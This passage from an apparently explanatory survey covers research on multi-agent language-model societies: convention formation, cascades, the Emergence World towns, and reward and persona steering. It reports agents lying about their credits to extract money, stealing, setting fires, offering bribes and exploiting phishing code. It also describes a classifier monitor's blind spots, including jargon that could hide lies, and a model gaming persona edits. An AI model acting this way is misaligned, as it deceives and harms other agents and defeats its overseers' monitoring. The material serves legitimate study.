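Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) carried out such a test in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. When agents choose between two words, each remembered meeting has four possible records, because the agent and its partner may each have used either word. An agent that remembers up to five meetings can therefore be in any of 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states. Flint and colleagues extracted the model's probability of choosing each word in each state, and used the resulting table to simulate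 whole populations without calling the model again.

The method was checked against text the model generated. In a version with three remembered meetings, the probabilities differed significantly for 4 of 64 histories, about as many as chance alone would produce. The simulated populations also closely matched populations of real language-model agents in the cases compared.

Across four models and eleven pairs of words, interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. When choosing between "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical preferences alone, but in populations, agents running two of the models settled on "her" and agents running the other two settled on "his".

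The method works because there are only two words. With ten words, each meeting has 100 possible records, and the same memory of five meetings has more than 10 billion possible states. Nobody could test them all, so an examiner would have to guess which histories matter or find a pattern that covers the untested ones.

Committed minorities can overturn these conventions too. Flint Ashery and colleagues let a group agree on one letter and then added agents that always used the other. The share needed to convert the group ranged from 2 per cent (one agent among 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Experiments with people had suggested a threshold of about 25 per cent, which would not have predicted either extreme.

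### Larger groups

Predictions of this kind often become more certain as the population grows. A few early coincidences can decide which word wins in a small group, but in a large one they average out and the group follows the tendencies in its table. When Flint and colleagues enlarged a population of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63 per cent to 72, 98 and then 100. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for one model and pair of words to around 10,000 for another.

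This makes small trials risky. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". An operator who tested three agents before launching a thousand would have predicted the wrong word.

Size has a different effect where agents see everyone, because a bigger group means a longer list to read. De Marzo and colleagues found that conformity in most models weakened as the list grew. Agreement would take too long to reach in practice beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In the 2026 tests, which covered groups of 20 to 500, conformity held steady or rose slightly with size while the agents' own leaning shrank. Both changes make it easier for a group to get stuck. The two sets of tests used different models and questions, so neither trend can be assumed to hold generally, and an operator would need to measure β and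 h at the size they intend to run.

### Who sees whom

In most real systems, an agent sees only its own contacts. Baumann and Starnini simulated a social network of 1,000 agents running on a small model, Mistral 7B. Some agents started by sharing a political post. Each of the others learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, decided whether to share it too, and reconsidered whenever the number went up.

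It would be convenient if only the fraction of contacts mattered, but it does not. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post passed it on at most 1 per cent of the time. When it saw 20 of 100, it did so between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Baumann and Starnini therefore measured the response separately for each number of contacts and each number of sharers. Because an agent gets a fresh chance to share each time the number of sharers rises, the chances accumulate. If it would share with probability 0.1 after seeing one sharer, 0.2 after two and 0.3 after three, then the probability that it has shared by the third is

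1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.496

Predictions built from these measurements closely matched the full simulations, including the share of initial sharers needed for a post to spread widely. As the authors acknowledge, this is unsurprising because their agents had no memory and responded only to the two numbers in the prompt. The failures of the simpler measurements are more informative. On a network with a few well-connected *hubs*, averaging the agents' responses over all numbers of contacts gave the prediction that posts would spread from almost no initial sharers. In the full simulations, it took between 6 and 15 per cent of agents to start a cascade that reached half the network.

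The averaged response could also be wrong in the other direction. On a sparse network, it failed to predict a cascade in which a post about gun rights reached most of the agents. An agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared this post, passed it on 82 per cent of the time, while the average implied 45 per cent. A response measured in one large group, as in De Marzo and colleagues' method, generally gave even worse predictions. No simple correction based on the shape of the network would have fixed these errors, because their size and even direction depended on the post.

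The full set of measurements took about two million queries per post and covers one model, one prompt and four posts. With these measurements, an operator can predict what happens on another network without further queries, as long as the tests covered the numbers of contacts that network's agents have.

Networks also change how easily a minority can take over. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed agents from the naming game on several networks, using the tables that Flint and colleagues had extracted. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won on every network. In one exception, GPT-4o agents choosing between "tall" and "short" settled on "tall" in almost every run when any agent could meet any other, but on "short" in at least 94.5 per cent of runs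 when each agent had four fixed partners.

The position of the committed agents mattered much more consistently. On the most unequal network, the median share needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent if they occupied the hubs, 16 per cent if they were placed at random and 35 per cent if they had the fewest contacts. For most models, a convention was easier to overturn on a network than in a population where every agent could meet every other. An operator who calculates a safe margin by assuming that all agents can meet may therefore overestimate how secure a networked society is.

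### Mixed populations and real arguments

Every group so far ran on a single model, but the agents in a *mixed population* run on different models. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that an operator could predict such a population's behaviour by measuring each model's conformity once and combining the numbers. In the study, seven models classified short texts, for instance as sarcastic or literal. When two models disagreed, one of them saw the other's answer and explanation and then answered again. An influence score measured how far this model's answers shifted towards the other's, from 0 for no shift to 1 for the largest possible shift.

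Models that answered consistently when alone could still be swayed by other agents. Gemma 27B almost always gave the same answer to the same text when alone, yet its influence score on the sarcasm task was 0.89. Among the larger models, those with more consistent answers tended to be easier to sway. Influence also depended on the pairing. GPT-OSS 20B was swayed more easily by copies of itself than by other models, while the reverse was true of Llama 70B. The listener's identity mattered more than the speaker's, so testing how each model responds to disagreement would capture a good part of the effect. Capturing the rest requires testing the actual pairs.

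El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, instead fitted their formula to groups that were already talking. They ran about 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents, which debated mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. Each agent had its own expertise or personality and exchanged written arguments with contacts labelled friendly or unfriendly. The formula uses the same S-shaped curve as before, but weights friendly and unfriendly contacts separately and gives each agent its own leaning.

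El and colleagues scored the formula's predictions so that always predicting no change would earn 50 per cent for a single round. On new questions, the formula scored between 75 and 86 per cent. When predicting all eight rounds from the opening opinions, it scored between 61 and 77 per cent, compared with 53 to 65 for assuming that nobody would change. It did about as well in a mixed group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is more encouraging than the results on pairs. However, this kind of prediction is less ambitious because it requires running and observing similar groups first. The formula also ignores the content of the agents' messages, so it cannot account for an unusually good argument.

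The collective outcome is hard to predict partly because it varies. El and colleagues ran each community four times with the same agents, question and network, and the four runs often ended differently. No formula could predict every run from the starting conditions. The formula could, however, predict how often each kind of outcome would occur, such as a lasting majority or a switch from one side to the other, with an average error of about three percentage points for mathematics and five for politics. That is useful for comparing two designs, but not precise enough to certify a society like the fishery in the earlier specification, where at most 5 per cent of runs may end with an agent starving.

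## Measuring a running society

These predictions are possible because the agents choose between a few known options. When agents can also pass laws, burn down a library or forget to recharge, nobody can list the outcomes in advance, so an operator has to run the society and decide what to record. *Emergence World* is a useful case because Akkil and colleagues published the formulas for their indicators along with the prompts and logs.

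### Five copies of one town

The study ran five copies of a small town, each with ten agents, for 15 days. Four of the towns each used a single model for all their agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four models. Everything else was the same, including the ten characters, among them a risk researcher named Kade, a resource strategist named Flora and a conflict mediator named Anchor.

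Agents can act only by calling tools, and they have more than 120 to choose from. Some tools work only in certain places, such as research tools in the library. Each agent has three kinds of memory: an automatic record of events, a diary it writes itself, and a set of labels describing its relationships with the others. The towns also receive New York's weather and real news.

An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more at regular meetings where agents present their achievements and vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. A law passes with 70 per cent of the vote and can change the constitution, create an agent or remove one.

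The software stores every action, message and vote. The five runs produced 70,489 logged actions, too many to read closely, so Akkil and colleagues reduced each run to eleven indicators, a scorecard they call deliberately partial.

### The eleven indicators

Two of the indicators cover survival and order. The first counts the agents alive at the end, with ten as the break-even mark, and any new agents the town has created. The second adds up successful punches, thefts and arson attacks. A separate count of *soft violations* covers lies, bribes and other misconduct through ordinary speech.

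Three more measures describe government. The share of votes in favour has a healthy band of 55 to 85 per cent. The other two are the number of new articles in the constitution and the number of new tools that agents have written and registered. Neither has a healthy band, and Akkil and colleagues point out that a long constitution could be a sign of too much regulation.

Another three measures, also without bands, cover activity. They are the share of buildings that at least three agents visited, the share of 117 non-criminal tools that at least three agents used, and the number of blog and noticeboard posts.

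The indicator for social ties has three parts:

bonds = ordered pairs of agents in which the first ever declared a relationship to the second / 90

richness = types of relationship used / 20

D = 1 − (sum over all types of pᵢ²)

Ten agents can form 90 ordered pairs. Simpson's index, D = 1 − Σpᵢ², is the probability that two relationships drawn at random (with replacement) are of different types, where pᵢ is the share of relationships that are of type i. D is 0 if every relationship is "collaborator" and 0.75 if four types are equally common. Healthy values are above 0.40 for bonds, 0.50 for richness and 0.75 for D.

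The last indicator pairs the Gini coefficient of the survivors' credits with *velocity*, the average number of credits an agent voluntarily transfers per day. A Gini below 0.40 with a velocity above 1 counts as healthy, and a Gini above 0.60 counts as heavily concentrated. Akkil and colleagues offer these ranges as aids to interpretation and do not derive them from societies known to be healthy.

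### Survivors, crimes and votes

The crime totals below come from the company's account of the study, in which Akkil and colleagues chart the crimes over time. The other figures come from the paper.

| | Claude | Gemini | Mixed | Grok | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Crimes | 0 | 683 | 352 | 183 | 2 |
| New constitutional articles | 32 | 12 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
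| Buildings visited by three or more agents | 88% | 94% | 100% | 65% | 24% |
| Tools used by three or more agents | 73% | 77% | 82% | 56% | 21% |
| Public posts | 249 | 281 | 360 | 18 | 12 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.59 | – | – |
| Velocity | 0.81 | 1.40 | 4.44 | – | – |

The GPT-5-mini town was the second safest by crime alone, but its agents neglected their own survival and all died within seven days.

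The crime totals are also hard to compare because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. The Gemini town had almost four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but the Grok town lasted only about four days, and both averaged around 45 crimes a day. Akkil and colleagues prefer cumulative counts because they show bursts and plateaus. That is a good reason to plot the count over time, but the final total doesn't show when crime surged or levelled off.

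The Claude town had no crimes, but its 98 per cent approval rate falls in the rubber-stamping range, even though the prompt told agents not to vote for everything. The voting procedure may have hidden some dissent. The proposer's vote counts automatically, and a proposal passes as soon as six more agents support it. If voting stops at that point, up to three opponents may not get to vote. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, which fits this explanation. Keeping each vote open until all ten agents had voted would show whether the procedure hid dissent.

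The Gemini town's approval rate was in the healthy band while its agents committed 683 crimes. The Claude town, the most stable of the five, missed the bands for voting, the economy and all three measures of social ties, and reached only the break-even mark for survival. Either the Claude town was unhealthy in most respects or the bands need revising. It is impossible to tell which from the scorecard without independent evidence of what a healthy town looks like.

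The mixed town ranked first for buildings, tools, posts and variety of relationships, although seven of its ten agents died. These indicators accumulate over the run and do not fall when an agent dies. The town's Gini coefficient of 0.59 is also misleading. It falls just short of the band for heavy concentration, but it is close to the maximum for three survivors, which is 0.67 when one of them owns everything. With ten survivors, the maximum would be 0.90.

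Where possible, an indicator should use the state of the world rather than the agents' announcements about it. The mixed town's survivors proposed creating a new agent called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, and two agents published a letter welcoming Lux. But Lux never appeared in the town's list of characters, so Akkil and colleagues correctly counted zero new agents.

A fixed scorecard also misses anything that nobody thought to count. In the mixed town, the Claude agent Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 tool calls, made four predictions to be scored later, and built a brick monument to the dead. Akkil and colleagues argue that such work can reveal more about a society than turnout does. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, takes this approach further. As an outside observer, she treats the AI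 Village, where 27 agents pursue shared goals for eight hours a day, as a field site and uses no formal benchmarks. Field observation can uncover behaviour worth counting, but it makes two societies hard to compare.

### Checking lies against the ledger

Press coverage tended to rank the models, as in Angelo's (2026) *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. But the Claude town had more confirmed deceptions than any other, which complicates that ranking.

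Agents use specific tools to punch and steal, so a program can count those acts directly, but a lie looks like any other message. Akkil and colleagues therefore had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read every logged action in batches of 50 and flag possible deception. They then checked each flag against the credit ledger, the voting records and the action log.

Most of the confirmed lies were about money. An agent would tell several others that it had no credits and would shut down unless each sent it one, while the ledger showed that it still had credits. In the Grok town, Mira made such appeals while holding about 15 credits. She kept making them for long enough that an out-of-date balance in her prompt could not explain it.

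| Town | Flagged | Confirmed | Declared experiments | Wrongly flagged | Could not be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fewer than half of the 81 flags were confirmed as ordinary deception. The classifier mistook some true reports of theft or arson for fabrications, so an operator who penalised every flagged agent would have punished witnesses. In the declared experiments, agents in the Claude town spread false claims to see how others would react. Akkil and colleagues leave open whether these count as violations.

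The check removes false alarms but cannot find lies that the classifier missed. The software counted any batch that failed to process as free of lies and cut long entries at 300 characters. The classifier also judged the agents in the Gemini town, which came from its own model family. Akkil and colleagues therefore call their counts lower bounds.

They also warn against comparing raw counts, because a lie told to five neighbours counts five times. The 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. Its 18 confirmed lies over 15 days are also roughly the same daily rate as the Grok town's four in about four days. The ledger check is good evidence that agents in the Claude town lied for money, but weak evidence that they lied more readily than agents in other towns.

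Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed deals across all five towns. The recipient returned the money in one of them, and no bribe succeeded. The number of offers is the better measure of what agents are willing to do, while the number of completed deals better measures how far the votes were corrupted.

### The same models in a mixed town

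Akkil and colleagues also compared how often agents on each model broke the rules in the mixed town and in a town of their own:

| Model | Share of actions that broke a rule, own town | Share in mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

They call the pattern *normative drift*, meaning that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. The Grok agents committed ten violations in 2,277 actions. At the Grok town's rate, they would have committed about 105, so chance cannot explain the drop.

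The change among the Claude agents comes from one agent, Kade. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and twice burned the library, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from her twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed town, and Kade had none in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. Even at Kade's mixed-town rate, an agent would have about a one-in-four chance of a clean record over that many actions. Chance is a less likely explanation because the other nine agents in the Claude town also had clean records, but Kade's three violations were all part of a single episode.

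Kade may not have adopted new norms. Nobody in the Claude town burned buildings, so its agents never had to respond to an arsonist, and perhaps any of them would have retaliated against one. Thefts from agents who had done Kade no harm would be better evidence of a change in norms. Researchers could also place a scripted arsonist in an otherwise peaceful Claude town and see whether its agents retaliate. Either way, a clean record among peaceful neighbours does not show how an agent will behave among violent ones, so the advice to test agents alongside the mix of agents they will work with still holds.

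The cause of the fall among the Grok agents is also uncertain. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the influence of a low-violation majority, but elsewhere they describe the Claude agents as surrounded by a high-violation majority. The figures support the first description, since two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown. However, Grok ran only three of the ten characters in the mixed town and all ten in its own, so a fairer comparison would use the same three characters in both.

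Akkil and colleagues attribute the rates to the model rather than the role. Kade's rate was 0.07 per cent on Claude in the mixed town and 3.6 per cent on Grok in the Grok town, but the neighbours changed as well as the model. Replacing Kade's model within the mixed town would separate the two effects. Anchor, the third Gemini agent, committed only three violations, although its role description includes an instruction to use physical confrontations. The model alone therefore does not explain why Flora and Mira did so much harm.

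The counts do not fully agree. The breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations in the mixed town, while the company's chart reaches 352. The breakdown lists 28 arson attacks by Flora, but the paper's account of her campaign gives 56. Neither source explains the differences.

Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. The paper suggests that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had begun to restrain themselves. The company's account reports that seven agents had died, which is a simpler explanation. One of them was Mira, who cast the decisive vote for her own removal. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* describes an agent in this town that voted to remove itself and its partner after the two had turned to arson. A chart of crimes per living agent would help distinguish restraint from a fall in the number of agents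 committing crimes because some had died.

### Warning signs in the first week

Akkil and colleagues report that the towns had visibly diverged within a week and that their final character was essentially fixed by then. They conclude that early warning looks feasible. The daily totals from the classifier, which include attempts and mentions of crimes as well as crimes, do show an early split:

| | Claude | GPT-5-mini | Mixed | Gemini | Grok |
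|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags by the end of day 3 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 90 | 244 |
| Survivors at the end | 10 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 0 |

The early totals differ widely, but they do not separate the towns that survived from those that died out. The town with the second-lowest total died out, and no agents died in the town with the second-highest. Energy and credits might be better warning signs, since an agent dies when it runs out of energy and needs credits to recharge.

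A week is also nearly half the run. The Grok and GPT-5-mini towns had died out by then, leaving nothing to predict. In the Claude town, the classifier flagged no actions in the first nine days and 29 after that, all for deception, so an operator who had approved the town after a clean first week would have missed all of them.

A proper test would set a forecasting rule in advance, such as one based on average energy on day 3, and apply it to new runs. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times, so they may already have enough data to begin.

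The company's account is less optimistic about early warning than the paper. It claims that coordination either takes hold completely or collapses at a tipping point, perhaps too quickly for an operator to step in. The paper also describes the towns as clustering around a few distinct outcomes. Five published runs cannot establish either claim, particularly as each town received a different label.

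Some of those labels do not follow their own definitions. The GPT-5-mini town is labelled as dysfunctional without governance, which requires an intact population, but all its agents died. The mixed town kept three of its ten agents, few enough to count as a collapse, but it is labelled as having complex dynamics instead. Akkil and colleagues applied the labels by hand and plan to have a language model do it, which would make the labelling more consistent only if the definitions fit the cases.

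### What one run per town can support

Akkil and colleagues published one representative run for each town. They say the exact numbers varied between runs but the general character of each town did not. If so, the contrast between the Claude and Grok towns is unlikely to be due to chance. Readers cannot check whether the towns' character stayed the same across runs, because the released logs cover only the representative ones.

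One surviving run is weak evidence that a town is stable, since a town that collapses in half its runs survives the other half. To show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 5 per cent of runs end in a death, an operator would need 59 runs without a death, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Having ten agents in each town does not reduce that number, because they face the same feuds and shortages, so their deaths are not independent.

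The design of the towns also affects what a crime count means. The simulator offers punching, theft and arson as tools. The prompt lists punching as a way to meet an agent's need for influence, then says that physical violence is criminal. Akkil and colleagues say they included the tools to create moral dilemmas, and they acknowledge that such counts are imperfect measures of crime. The counts measure how each model responded to these temptations as the prompt worded them, and different wording might change the results.

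Akkil and colleagues chose the four models partly for their low cost, and all four now have successors. They say that they are not ranking the models and that each developer's flagship model might behave differently. They present their findings as examples of what the platform can measure and make no claims about causes.

The company draws the stronger conclusion that formally verified safety architectures must become a foundation of autonomous AI. The company builds agent systems for businesses, according to Verdict, so it has a commercial interest in how people read the study. The paper supports the conclusion with theoretical results on the limits of training and filtering, but the experiment did not compare towns with and without verified safeguards. A system that blocked theft would stop thefts whatever the agents intended, but it would not have saved the GPT-5-mini town, whose agents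 died because they did too little.

### The second season

The company began a second season on 29 June 2026 with newer models. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes eight towns, one of them mixed, while Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counts seven. A Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, adds that the town of Grok agents ended on the fourth day, when they ran out of energy. The first season's Grok town, which used an older model, also ended on the fourth day, but the same company ran both seasons on its own platform, and no independent replication appears to exist.

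This time the researchers also measured how the towns responded to planned shocks. On the fourth day they started a phishing campaign that offered free credits and code for the agents to run. Qubit reports that one agent in the Gemini town identified the attack within minutes and that the agents warned one another. But another agent used code from the attackers' page to raise its balance, and three days later it set fire to the bank. The town would have passed an evaluation that tested only whether the agents recognised the attack.

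On the tenth day, a false notice claimed that human lawmakers were planning to shut the towns down. Agents in the DeepSeek town found within three hours that no such law existed. Over the next five days, they still cited the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, including 56 by the agent that had published the correction. An operator therefore has to track what agents do after they receive a correction to find out whether it has worked.

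The second season also showed a limit of indicators that depend on reading messages, because every town developed its own jargon. In the Mistral town, agents used the phrase "the ledger remembers who" 4,927 times, to mean that past misconduct would eventually catch up with an agent. *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports that up to half the messages in some towns were indecipherable. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) is sceptical of much of the coverage but agrees with the company's co-founder Satya Nitta that observing agents is different from understanding them. A classifier trained on ordinary English could miss a lie told in such jargon, or flag a harmless message as one. The researchers could still check an agent's claim about its balance against the ledger, but only after working out that the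 agent had made one.

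## Changing the outcome through the agents

An operator who can measure a run can try to improve the next one by changing the agents. Suppose five agents fish a shared lake and the stock collapses in the ninth round, after 45 catches. Under the specification, the run as a whole counts as a failure, but this does not show which catches to discourage. Working out how much each action contributed to the result is the problem of *credit assignment*. It is hard in a society because each agent sees and controls only a small part of the run, and a large catch may do its damage several rounds later.

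Giving every agent the group's score does not solve the problem. An agent that fished modestly gets the same bad score as the one that emptied the lake. When the group succeeds, an agent that did nothing gets the same good score as those that did the work. This second case is known as the *lazy agent problem*, and it is why Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) consider group reward ineffective in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*.

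A more direct approach is to go back, change one action and rerun everything after it. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with a team of two language-model agents, one that plans a solution and one that writes it. They replaced one message with several alternatives, finished the run four times for each, and ranked the alternatives by average result. This ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 reruns, compared with 0.29 for a model trained on the same runs to predict the value of each message.

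This works only if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run, except chance events that the program can draw again. A simulator can save the whole state of the world and every agent's memory, but agents on the open internet cannot rewind their surroundings. The number of reruns is also a problem in long simulations. The teams that Chen and colleagues studied made between two and ten decisions per run, whereas *Emergence World* logged 70,489 actions. With four alternatives and four reruns of each, assigning credit to all of those actions would take more than a million partial reruns.

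Shapley values, another method, credit an agent with its average contribution to every possible group of the others. With ten agents there are 1,024 possible groups, and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the method as principled but often too computationally demanding. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) covers substitutes that need less computation, such as having a language model judge each agent's contribution from the whole record.

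### Learning a reward from whole runs

In August 2026, Caftory and colleagues proposed *multi-agent reward prediction*, which estimates credit by comparing many complete runs. Each agent has its own policy, the rule that turns what it sees into an action, and sees only the area around it. The method repeats four steps:

1. Run the society and score the whole run with a social metric, such as efficiency.
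2. Take pairs of stored runs and record which one scored higher.
3. Train one reward model, shared by all the agents, to agree with these rankings.
4. Let each agent learn by trial and error to collect as much predicted reward as it can.

The reward model takes what one agent saw and did at one moment and returns a number. Adding up these numbers over run x gives a sum, s(x), and the model's predicted probability that run x is better than run y is

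P(x better than y) = exp(s(x)) / [exp(s(x)) + exp(s(y))]

If the predicted rewards sum to 3 for the first run and 1 for the second, the model gives the first run an 88 per cent chance of being the better one. If the metric ranked the second run higher, training lowers the predicted rewards for the agents' actions in the first run and raises those for the second. Pairs with a large difference in score count for more. Actions that keep appearing in the worse runs end up with lower predicted rewards, even though nobody labels individual actions as good or bad.

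Caftory and colleagues illustrate this with two runs of an apple-gathering game, each with three agents. In the first run, the agents eat lone apples, which have no other apples nearby to help them grow back. In the second, they leave lone apples uneaten and collect more overall. The *joint* variant adds up the three agents' predicted rewards in each run and requires the second total to be higher, which lowers the reward for eating a lone apple. The *local* variant compares one agent's record from each run and gives each record the rank of its run. Because agents in the first run typically ate lone apples, this variant also learns to discourage eating them.

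The variants differ more when agents in the same run behave differently. Suppose only two of the three agents in the first run ate lone apples. The joint variant can attribute the whole difference between the runs to those two. The local variant will sometimes compare the careful third agent with an equally careful agent from the better run, and must then treat the third agent as worse. Such errors may average out over many comparisons. Caftory and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are coarse and noisy, and that the method benefited from their agents' tendency to behave alike.

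### What happened in Harvest

The experiments used Harvest, the game for which Perolat and colleagues devised their social metrics, with five agents and five runs for each objective. When agents received a reward of 1 for each apple they ate and learned with PPO, a standard training algorithm, they stripped the map of apples and never recovered, whatever settings the researchers tried. With predicted rewards, both variants escaped the collapse and settled into stable cooperation.

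The joint variant's reward model gave less reward for eating an apple with no neighbours than for eating one with apples on all four sides. The differences between the situations tested were statistically significant (p < 0.001), and nobody had programmed them. The local variant's predictions showed no significant difference of this kind, yet its agents cooperated about as well. Either its rewards encouraged restraint in a way the test missed, or its agents held back for another reason.

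The improvement may come from the stored runs, up to 5,000 of which are used to train the reward model. Caftory and colleagues suggest that these runs may preserve information from before a collapse, which PPO discards. DQN, an older algorithm that also reuses past experience, eventually escaped the collapse with ordinary apple rewards, though it needed far more training. The main comparison was with agents rewarded for their own apples. Training agents directly on the group's score, with the same access to stored runs, would show how much the reward model contributes.

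Changing the goal requires only a different metric and a newly trained reward model. Adding peace or sustainability to efficiency worked as well as adding equality had, though with equality the agents over-harvested more before they recovered.

Caftory and colleagues call the method a proof of concept because they tested it in only one environment. Harvest may also suit it unusually well, since its agents are alike and a formula ranks the runs consistently, whereas human judges might contradict themselves. They add that scoring whole runs makes it hard to trace large effects to the brief or rare actions that caused them. A single arson attack in a town like those of *Emergence World* could be such an action.

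### Rewards written by hand

Earlier researchers wrote the social part of the reward themselves. Hughes and colleagues gave each agent the reward

own payoff − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which it is ahead of others)

where both averages run over all the other agents and smooth each agent's payoffs over time. The number α works like envy and β like guilt.

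Guilt and envy had different effects in Harvest and in Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents did well because two of them regularly cleaned the river, while envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent among five was enough to sustain the apples because it fined agents that took too many. Each fine reduced the reward of the agent that imposed it by 1 and that of its target by 50, so the group lost a large part of its gains to fines.

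These penalties help agents learn because they arrive promptly. An agent that takes too many apples incurs a guilt penalty or a fine long before the apples run out. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared.

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) instead rewarded agents for influencing one another. Each agent estimates how another would have behaved if the first had acted differently, and gets a larger reward when its actual choice made a bigger difference. In Cleanup, one agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so others could infer from its movements that there were apples they could not see. Groups trained this way scored higher than the earlier results of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. But Jaques and colleagues warn that influence need not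 be cooperative; an agent that scares others away from the apples also influences them.

The fairness reward requires agents to see what others earn, which they rarely can outside a simulation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then applies that prediction to what other agents see and do to estimate how well they are doing. In Cleanup and a game about volunteering, the best of these agents matched agents that could see the true rewards. In the paper's version of Harvest, the agents that could see the true rewards produced more, but nearly all the extra went to one agent.

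All these rewards give agents a motive, and the designer has to guess which motive will lead to the desired outcome. The results for guilt and envy show that a guess that works in one game can work badly in another. Multi-agent reward prediction avoids this guess by starting from the desired outcome, but its learned reward is harder to inspect than a formula with two weights.

### Simulated feedback and rewritten personas

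The agents in these games were small neural networks that learned from scratch. Agents built on language models already have habits, and an operator can change those habits by training the model or rewriting its instructions.

*Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at training. The researchers placed 100 agents on a grid and gave them controversial questions. An agent drafted an answer, its neighbours rated and criticised it, and the agent revised it. The researchers used 169,000 examples from these exchanges to train a separate, smaller model to imitate highly rated answers, criticise answers and repair bad ones. On a test with prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, human raters gave this model 8.23 out of 10, compared with 2.52 for the model it started from.

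Liu and colleagues used the simulated society to generate training data. They tested the trained model's answers to questions but did not put copies of it back into a society, so their results concern single agents, not a collective outcome.

PersonaEvolve leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the agents' *personas*, the character descriptions in their prompts. Wang, Lucas and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Implicit Behavioral Alignment of Language Agents in High-Stakes Crowd Simulations* for a simulated school shooting with 80 civilians. They wanted the crowd to behave realistically, so they aimed to match shares estimated by crisis-response experts: 28 per cent of people run with the crowd, 26 per cent hide where they are, 12 per cent run and then hide, 12 per cent run alone, 12 per cent freeze and 10 per cent fight. Without steering, the agents almost always hid or ran.

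After each run, a language model sorts the agents into these six categories. The program selects agents from categories with too many members and gives each a target category with too few, favouring the categories with the largest shortfall. A language model then rewrites the selected agents' personalities and backstories to fit their targets, and the simulation runs again. One agent, a maths teacher, kept hiding even after several rewrites had made him anxious and passive, because his classroom had plenty of places to hide. He fought after the program changed his target and gave him a persona that valued heroism.

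With new personas, the share of the crowd that would have to act differently to match the experts fell from 47 to 16 per cent, averaged over four models. Telling each agent what to do reduced it to 19 per cent, and worked better than new personas for two of the four models. Wang and colleagues still prefer personas, because an agent following instructions may hide even when it is beside an open exit. The new personas also reduced the mismatch in an office building, to 25 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the original personas and 17 per cent for personas rewritten for that building.

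Credit assignment is easy here because the collective outcome is a count of what individuals did. If too many agents hide, PersonaEvolve can pick some of them to rewrite. If the goal were instead for a fish stock to survive for a year, the outcome would not show which agents to rewrite, so PersonaEvolve would need another way to decide who was responsible.

### Gaming, newcomers and other people's agents

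Training on a metric encourages agents to find shortcuts to a high score. Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing, and a reward for total output would not discourage this. In PersonaEvolve, the language model sometimes wrote commands such as "always fight" into personas that were supposed to describe character. Wang and colleagues responded by limiting which parts of a persona the model could edit and how much it could write. A more general safeguard is to keep some metrics out of training and use them only to check the result.

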